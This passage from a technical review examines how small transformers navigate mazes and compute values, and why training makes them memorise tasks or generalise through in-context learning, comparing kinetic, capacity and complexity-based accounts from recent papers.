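Fang and Rajan tested these possibilities by restricting which tokens could attend to which. Their findings supported the first possibility. The model needs attention among the memory tokens to prepare the results, but the query can use those results without reading through the whole route. Together with the earlier masking experiment, this is better evidence than decoding alone because it also shows what information the decision requires.

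It is not complete evidence for every step, though, because Fang and Rajan did not change the decoded angle and check whether the model then went in the new direction. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports such a test on a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan. That model also represents the direction of its destination. When the researchers set this representation to a chosen direction, the model followed that direction over 12 moves with a median deviation of 18.1 degrees. When they removed the representation, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

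The Manhattan model stores its map in its weights, because the streets were the same throughout training. The model therefore doesn't show how a transformer builds a map from context. But it does show that an angle can guide a transformer's choices, which makes Fang and Rajan's explanation of the grids more plausible.

### The comparison with episodic memory

Fang and Rajan designed their tasks with animals in mind. A rat can find its way in a new place after little experience, which step-by-step value learning does not explain well. One proposed explanation is episodic memory, the ability to recall particular past events. In mammals, this memory depends on the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which are also involved in navigation.

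A transformer's keys and values resemble such a memory, since a query can retrieve a particular past step by its content. Melo (2022), in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, had already described a transformer agent as building an episodic memory from recent experiences through its layers. Fang and Rajan add that a memory can hold conclusions drawn from other memories as well as a record of what happened. For example, it can hold a tag on a step that later turned out to lead to a reward.

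They also found that the model's internal representations resemble some that neuroscientists associate with the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. For instance, both use a common layout for places that look different. This makes the idea worth testing in animals, but it is not evidence that brains use the same algorithm, because any system that navigates well in similar spaces may come to represent position and direction. Unlike a rat, the transformer also learned from labels that gave the best action, and it keeps every step it has read.

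The detailed analysis is also limited to one selected model. Fang and Rajan trained with five random seeds, each with two settings for dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Another run might have produced a different algorithm with similar accuracy. They examined a six-layer version too, but even that is tiny compared with language models, and a grid of 25 squares is simple enough to navigate using an angle.

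### Intermediate results in another tree task

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a closely related problem in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning*. Their six-layer transformer received the connections of a 16-node tree in random order, along with the root and a goal, and had to write out the path between them. It produced the correct path for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 trees it had not seen before.

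The model works backwards from the goal. Its first layer joins the two ends of each connection, much as a previous-token head does. At the final position, each later layer then moves one step up the tree, so together they cover paths of up to five steps. For longer paths, the model also works backwards from other nodes and stores these pieces of path at token positions that have no other use, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. Later layers join the pieces.

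When the researchers replaced the contents of the register tokens with those from another tree, predictions did not change for paths of up to four steps and hardly changed for five. For longer paths, the replacement had a large effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the stored pieces when a path needs more layers than the model has.

In both studies, a transformer stores intermediate results at earlier positions. But on short paths, Brinkmann's model searches at the position where it must answer, which Fang and Rajan found their model did not do. The difference may come from the tasks, since in Fang and Rajan's mazes one tagged route can serve any query.

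### Models that do seem to compute values

Other work shows that value learning can take place inside a transformer. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that estimate values from context. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, extended the theory to ordinary attention with a softmax. They constructed a transformer in which each layer $l$ updates the estimated value $v_l(s)$ of the query by

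$$v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} K_k\left[R_k + \gamma\, v_l(S_k) - v_l(S_{k-1})\right]$$

Step $k$ goes from place $S_{k-1}$ to $S_k$ and earns the reward $R_k$. The attention weight $K_k$ is larger if the step started from a place similar to $s$. The brackets again hold the temporal-difference error. Each layer makes one update, so a model with 15 layers makes 15 updates in one forward pass. Xie and colleagues also prove that these weights minimise a particular training loss.

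This suggests another way to interpret the maze results, in which value could be decoded only within a few steps of the reward. If each layer carries value back by one step, three layers can't carry it much farther than that. Fang and Rajan's model may therefore do some value updating. But this updating couldn't explain the model's correct choices in distant parts of the maze, and the model learned to name actions rather than estimate values.

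*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of value learning in Llama 3 70B. In one task, the model made two choices between left and right, and only the second earned a reward. It often learned the best choices by trial and error, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that varied with the temporal-difference error of a Q-learning program. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with this error, and switching it off made the model's choices worse.

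The researchers also gave Llama the recorded moves of Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid. Llama predicted the agents' next moves better when the record showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones, so it was not just copying sequences of moves. Switching off four features that matched the temporal-difference error lowered its accuracy, while switching off the least correlated features had little effect. That control is fairly weak, because the least correlated features may also have been less active.

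The grid had a fixed start and a fixed goal, and Llama was predicting agents that used Q-learning. Tracking the agents' values would be useful for predicting their behaviour, even if it isn't the best way to find a reward in a new environment. The results of Demircan and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Fang and Rajan.

### Good decisions without ideal inference

In theory, decision pretraining should lead to Bayesian behaviour. Suppose a model has tried two slot machines and the evidence gives machine A a 70 per cent chance of being the better one. An ideal predictor of the best action would give A a probability of 0.7. Choosing at random with these probabilities is Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method for balancing exploration and reward.

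Chen and colleagues tested whether trained models do this on such problems, known as bandits. In the standard versions, only the number of tries and the total reward for each machine matter, so the order of the tries should make no difference. But sorting the tries by reward systematically changed the models' predictions, and so did replacing individual rewards with others that had the same total.

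The researchers had two variants of the model that also predict rewards simulate how the game would continue. An ideal Bayesian can't expect its beliefs to shift in a particular direction, so its average belief after the simulated tries should equal its current one. Almost all the tests found a systematic difference. However, each test used 5,000 samples, so even small deviations would be statistically significant, and the tiny p-values don't show that the errors were large.

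One of these variants did nearly as well as Thompson sampling on the slot machines despite failing the tests. Preventing another model from seeing the order of the tries necessarily removed the effect of sorting, but the model still failed the other tests.

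## Why training yields memorising or generalising circuits

In the main Markov-chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, the same two-layer transformer memorised the chains when it trained on only a few, but formed an induction circuit when it trained on many. Training loss alone doesn't explain this, because a model that has memorised its training tasks needs less context to predict well. Memorising therefore almost always gives a lower training loss, even with many tasks, so it is puzzling that models learn to generalise at all, and that some later stop.

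### Data properties and fading

Early work on this question trained models to label images of handwritten characters. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan and colleagues gave each character a fixed label, which a model could store in its weights. Many prompts also contained labelled images of the character to be labelled, so the model could instead copy the label from the prompt. Models learned to copy when the data had many characters, varied images of each, and prompts in which the same character tended to recur. On many other kinds of data, they quickly stored the labels and never learned to copy. When a few characters were very common and most were rare, as with words in ordinary text, a model could do both.

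*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that copying can fade if training continues long enough, even when it works as well in principle as storing the labels. Both papers use "in-context learning" to mean copying the label of a matching item, rather than using the context in any way.

### A race between two circuits

A network may generalise because it learns to copy before it has finished memorising, even though it has enough capacity to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested this explanation in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. Another possibility is that models generalise when they have no capacity left to memorise.

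Their data consisted of $K$ items, each a random vector with a fixed label of +1 or −1. A prompt listed 100 labelled items and then repeated one of them without its label. The network had one attention layer followed by a feed-forward block. One attention layer is enough for copying here because each item shares a token with its label. When $K$ was far below 10,000, the networks memorised the labels, but when it was far above, they learned to copy the label from the prompt and so could label new items.

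To explain this threshold, Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model that adds two scores. The feed-forward block computes one from the queried item alone, and the attention head computes the other from the labels in the prompt. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the head picks out the matching item, and $w$ sets how much the label it finds counts. Early in training, they grow according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}$$

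where $N$ is the number of items in the prompt. The factor $c_1$ is the average probability that the feed-forward block still gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$ is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on the same block. At first $c_1$ is about one half. It falls as the block memorises labels, which slows the growth of copying because less error remains to correct. If it falls to zero soon enough, copying never develops.

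If the block can't memorise anything, copying takes a time $t_{\text{copy}}$ of about $N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}$, where $\beta_0$ is the starting value of $\beta$. In general, the network learns to copy if

$$t_{\text{copy}} < 2\int_0^{\infty} c_1(t)\,dt$$

The right-hand side measures how long the block takes to memorise the data. It would be infinite if the block lacked the capacity to finish. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments it grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$ but stayed finite for every $K$ from 500 to 50,000, so the network had enough capacity on both sides of the threshold.

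These results predict that the threshold rises as $N^{1.43}$, so doubling the length of the prompt multiplies it by about 2.7. In the full network, the measured exponent was 1.41. The theory also predicts that small differences in the starting weights decide the outcome near the threshold. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with 9,666 items and different random starting weights. Most either learned to copy fairly early or never did.

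The same model can explain fading. Once the network copies well, little error is left, so memorisation becomes very slow but continues. As the feed-forward block takes over from copying, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, gradually shrinks $w$ to zero. In these experiments, however, copying faded only when the penalty was heavier on the attention head than on the feed-forward block.

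### Two thresholds in one model

Gibson and colleagues found that timing and capacity both matter, but at different numbers of training chains. All their models first predicted from how often each state had occurred, ignoring the order. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains went on to memorise them, while those trained on more switched abruptly to the induction circuit. At 94 chains, 64 models with different starting weights split into two groups, as Nguyen and Reddy's had. Some formed the circuit early, and the others had not formed it after 50,000 training steps.

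Gibson and colleagues describe the model's prediction as a mixture of what two circuits predict:

$$\hat{\pi} = \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ when circuit $a$ gives the actual next state a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. The weights $\vartheta$ for circuit $a$ and $1 - \vartheta$ for circuit $b$ also scale how much each circuit learns from an error. At $\vartheta = 0.9$, other things being equal, the training signal is nine times as strong for circuit $a$ as for circuit $b$. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit develops, even if the other would eventually have performed better.

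They tested this by changing how fast each circuit formed. To slow the induction circuit, they cut the training signal for attention to the previous state by 90%, without changing what the model computed in a forward pass. With this change and ten times as many training steps, the threshold roughly doubled. To speed up memorisation, they gave the second feed-forward block a vector that identified the true chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold. Neither change much affected how fast the other circuit formed.

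Slowing the learning of the induction circuit is the cleaner test, because it doesn't change what the model can store or compute. Telling the model which chain produced the sequence saves training time, but it also lets memorising reach a lower loss, because the model no longer has to identify the chain from the sequence.

Above 94 chains, models that had learned to generalise could still memorise later. The more chains there were, the longer this took. Gibson and colleagues fitted the delay with a formula that grows as

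$$\frac{1}{(K_2^* - K)^2}$$

where $K$ is the number of chains and $K_2^*$ is about 7,000. This part of the delay would be four times as long with 5,000 chains as with 3,000, and infinite at 7,000. A separate estimate used the share of chains on which the model beat the ideal generalising predictor. That share fell steadily once there were more than about 256 chains, and a straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000.

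Both figures are extrapolations, and no finite training run can show that a model will never memorise. The evidence that capacity sets the limit comes mainly from the smaller model, which only encodes, averages and decodes. Its limit grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to the 100 numbers needed for a full transition table. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the limit tenfold, while adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed it. Turning a task vector into the right transition probabilities therefore seems harder than telling the chains apart. Gibson and colleagues call this cause only likely.

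### What starts an induction circuit

The outcome near 94 chains depends on how soon the induction circuit forms. Weak regularities in the data start both heads forming, so the circuit can form sooner than their dependence on each other might suggest. The second head needs the first head's record of the previous state, and that record seems useless without the second head.

In a random chain with ten states, the average probability of returning to the same state after two steps is about 10.8 per cent, rather than 10. Attending to the previous state therefore improves predictions slightly even without a second head. Gibson and colleagues removed this regularity by redrawing the second-to-last state. As their theory predicted, the first head's bias towards the previous state then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The second head starts learning from a different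 regularity. States that often follow the current state tend to have more copies of the current state before them, so the second head has something to match even when the first head spreads its attention evenly.

Nguyen and Reddy found a similar effect in their labelling task. If a prompt contains more +1 labels than −1 labels, the queried item is slightly more likely to be labelled +1. This pushes $w$ towards positive values, where copying can develop. When they gave every prompt exactly 50 labels of each kind, far fewer networks learned to copy.

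In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer attention model that starts with all weights at zero and learns to recall the label of an item from a list. They proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of these mattered at the end, and they correspond to the three steps of an induction head: recording the previous item, matching and copying. When the researchers trained only these three, the induction head formed slightly sooner than in the full model.

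The theories predict different relationships between formation time and the context length $N$. Nguyen and Reddy found that formation time is proportional to $N$, while Gibson and colleagues derived $N/\log N$ and Muşat and colleagues derived $N^2$. Going from 256 to 512 tokens would multiply formation time by 2, 1.8 and 4 respectively. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks, architectures and starting weights differ, but they show that a formula from one small model is a poor guide to another. Even in Gibson and colleagues' set-up, the dependence on length nearly disappeared in some models when they switched to the AdamW optimiser, and their formula failed with rotary encoding, a common way of representing positions.

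Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extend this approach to a wide class of tasks, including chains of several lookups. They describe a small set of simple weight patterns, such as one that attends to the previous position. A model that starts as a combination of these patterns remains one throughout training. For such models, they prove that the statistics of the data affect the competition between learning from context and storing associations. When several in-context circuits could solve the task, the starting weights determine which one forms, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. In their experiments, models starting with other weights also moved towards these patterns, but they have not proved that this will happen.

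### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the same transitions without reference to circuits. They treat training as if it were a Bayesian choice between the memorising and generalising predictors. The log odds in favour of memorising after $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks are

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma\, N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$ measures how much more complex that predictor is. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor, and they fit $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformer's predictions. The transformer's output should then be a mixture of the two predictors, with a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorising one.

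Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.1$ and the complexity term is 10. After 2,500 steps, $\eta = 0.1 \times 50 - 10 = -5$, so the memorising predictor has a weight of less than 1 per cent. After 10,000 steps the two terms are equal and the weight is one half, and after 40,000 steps it is almost 1. The model generalises first because the generalising predictor is simpler, then memorises as evidence accumulates for the memorising predictor, which fits the data better.

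Memorising takes over at the time $N^*$ when the two terms are equal:

$$\gamma\,\Delta L(D)\,(N^*)^{1-\alpha} = \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

In the example, $1-\alpha$ is one half, so doubling the complexity term quadruples $N^*$. The formula predicts that the time to fading grows faster than the number of tasks, that the shift is sigmoidal in $N^{1-\alpha}$, and that behaviour changes quickly near the crossover. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed all three predictions in urn experiments, although the last two models to fade did so later than predicted.

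With three parameters fitted to each set of 11 training runs, the theory closely reproduced the transformers' predictions, including for combinations of training time and task diversity left out of the fit. The average $R^2$ in linear regression was 0.97. The theory explains the effect of model size less well. Models with wider feed-forward blocks memorised more, which corresponds in the theory to a smaller penalty $\beta$ on complexity. But the researchers had to fit $\beta$ separately for each width, so this mostly restates the finding.

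### Where the accounts agree, and how to separate them

On all these accounts, more tasks delay memorisation, and a model may generalise for a while because it has not yet learned the memorising solution, which fits better. Gibson et al. and Wurgaft et al. write the prediction in the same form, as a weighted mixture. The accounts differ on why generalisation comes first. In the kinetic account, the generalising circuit forms sooner, while in the other, generalisation is the simpler solution. Simplicity and speed often go together, since a simple circuit is likely to be quick to learn.

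Slowing a circuit without changing the data or the model can distinguish the two explanations. Both ideal predictors keep the same loss and compressed size, so the formula doesn't predict a change in the threshold, but the threshold doubled. Wurgaft and colleagues could still refit their constants, which they expect to depend on how the transformer learns, but if the constants have to be refitted after every such change, the theory hasn't predicted the result.

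Another test would be to repeat training runs near the boundary. The formula gives a single mixture for a given training time and number of tasks, so each model should fall somewhere in between. A race should instead produce some models that mostly memorise and others that mostly generalise, as Nguyen and Reddy observed. The classification task used by Wurgaft and colleagues would suit this test because it closely resembles Nguyen and Reddy's. The theory from Wurgaft and colleagues doesn't yet cover the Markov-chain task, where a model can also count either single states or pairs.

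The accounts also explain permanent generalisation differently. Gibson and colleagues attribute it to the model running out of capacity. In the formula, $N^*$ can grow towards infinity simply because the two predictors give nearly the same answers when there are very many tasks, so $\Delta L$ approaches zero. The small model without a decoder layer supports the capacity explanation, because its limit fell tenfold although the data, and therefore $\Delta L$, were the same, but one could again describe this as a higher penalty on complexity.

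### Choosing separately for each input

Both theories describe a model as a whole, but a model can memorise common items and still use the context for rare ones. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, capture this with a gate that depends on the input:

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\, g(x) + \left(1-\alpha(\tilde{x})\right) h(\tilde{x})$$

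Here $x$ is the queried item and $\tilde{x}$ is the whole prompt. The predictor $g$ uses only stored labels, while $h$ combines the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to those of items similar to $x$. The researchers prove that a gate trained by ordinary gradient methods comes to favour whichever predictor has had the lower loss on that kind of input.

How good $g$ can be depends on how often the item has occurred. With $C$ possible labels and $N_x$ occurrences of item $x$, a standard estimator's loss exceeds the best possible by about

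$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N_x}{N_x}$$

With ten labels, this is roughly 0.21 nats after 100 occurrences and 0.004 after 10,000. The error of $h$ doesn't shrink this way, because irrelevant labels in the prompt always add some noise. Copying should therefore fade first for common items and last for rare ones.

Small transformers behaved as the theory predicted. With five common and five rare classes, copying disappeared sooner for the common ones, and for a time the same model used memory for some classes and the context for others. With 95 rare classes, copying lasted longer. It never faded when the researchers made the items so noisy that stored labels were unreliable. The theory doesn't explain why copying sometimes fades when both methods work equally well, as in the 2023 study of fading, a question Chan and colleagues leave open.

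They also tested the idea on Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where people live, half of them with invented names of people and cities. It learned the real pairs of person and city and half of the invented ones. Then they put a different city in the prompt, for example saying that Kaitlyn lives in the imaginary "Kjheergg" before asking where she lives. The original model always gave the city in the prompt. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised city, and even when it didn't, it assigned that city a higher probability than the original model had.

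This result is evidence that a newly stored answer can override the prompt, much as stored capitals did in the experiments of Fouilhé and colleagues. It is weaker evidence for Chan and colleagues' interpretation, that in-context learning can fade in real language models, because the model may have kept its ability to learn from context and used it less for these eight people.

### A hybrid of memory and context

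The gate determines whether the model uses stored labels or copies from similar items. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that a model can end up doing neither.

They trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward blocks on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters. Each prompt had two labelled images and a third image to label, which always showed the same character as one of the first two. Every character kept its label throughout training. Copying appeared early and then faded, as in the earlier work.

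To find out what replaced it, Singh and colleagues used four kinds of test prompt. Suppose that character X always had the label 24 in training, character Y had 25, and the model now has to label an X. The table gives the answer that each strategy would produce:

| Labelled images in the prompt | Copying the paired label | Stored label alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| X with 0, Y with 1 | 0 | 24 | Guess |
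| Two other characters, neither with 24 | Guess | 24 | Guess |
| Two other characters, one of them with 24 | Guess | 24 | 24 |
| X with 25, Y with 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

By the end of training, the model needed the right label to appear somewhere in the prompt, but it ignored which character the label was attached to. When the stored label was in the prompt on the wrong character, the model gave it in 98.7 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random between the two labels shown. It also gave the stored label when the researchers swapped the labels. Plain memorisation could explain both results, but it would not explain why the model did barely better than chance when the label was missing from the prompt.

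This model's weights hold the association, and the context limits the possible answers, so a two-way division between memory and learning from context would misclassify it. A researcher who only swapped the labels would conclude that it answered from memory, and one who only removed the right label would conclude that it had learned from the context. On the broad definition, this still counts as in-context learning, although the model infers no new pairing.

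### Circuits that share parts

Nguyen and Reddy assumed that copying and memorising use separate parts of the network, but in the model of Singh and colleagues, copying and the hybrid share the whole second layer. The heads in that layer find a label and copy it to the output. Only the first layer changes. Its heads act as previous-token heads while the model copies, but later they attend to their own position, so each label carries information only about itself.

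The researchers showed this by combining weights from different stages of training. When they paired the second layer from the end of training with the first layer from any earlier stage after the initial learning phase, the model behaved as it had at that stage. Freezing the first layer partway through training stopped the shift towards the hybrid.

This sharing helps to explain why copying appears. When Singh and colleagues assigned new labels in every prompt, so that only copying could work, the model learned very slowly. When they gave it the finished second layer of a model that used the hybrid, it learned to copy quickly. They repeated this with second layers from a model that could learn only the hybrid. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences worked, but earlier and later ones did not. Once the hybrid had fully formed, copying no longer emerged, even on data that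 allowed both.

They summarise these dynamics in a toy loss function:

$$\left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \kappa\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

The starred vectors are the values to learn, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The vector $a$ represents the first layer's role in copying, $d$ represents its role in the hybrid, and $b$ and $c$ represent the shared second layer. Because $d$ is longer, it takes more time to learn. The last term penalises keeping both $a$ and $d$. With $\mu$ above zero, copying can't bring the loss to zero, so $a$ grows first and later shrinks as $d$ replaces it.

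If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy should last. Copying is probably at a disadvantage because it has to match two different drawings of a character, while the hybrid links a drawing to a fixed label. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching image in the prompt identical to the queried one, and copying no longer faded. With the same change, copying also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer, though it normally fades much more slowly in models of that size.

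A model can also use labels in a similar way before it learns to use the full context. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, trained a small transformer on three tasks, each of which labelled the same 64 classes differently. Each prompt contained four labelled items from one task, followed by another item whose label the model had to predict and could not simply copy.

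Accuracy rose in three steps. At first the model did not use the examples and was right 30 to 40 per cent of the time, about what choosing among three stored labels would give. It then attended to the labels but not to their items, which raised accuracy to about 75 per cent. Finally it linked each label to its item and reached 100 per cent. When the researchers used several attention heads per layer, the accuracy curve became smoother, but the circuits still changed abruptly.

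The labels alone help a model rule out answers. Suppose there are only two tasks, no two items share a label within a task, and the queried item is "red" in one task and "blue" in the other. If "blue" already belongs to another item in the prompt, the answer must be "red". Minegishi and colleagues connect this stage with Min and colleagues' finding that language models still do well when the example labels are random. The connection is plausible but indirect, because Minegishi and colleagues studied a small model with three known tasks. Even that model's final circuit only works out which of the three stored tasks applies, so a model that uses every pairing in the prompt may still be retrieving a task.
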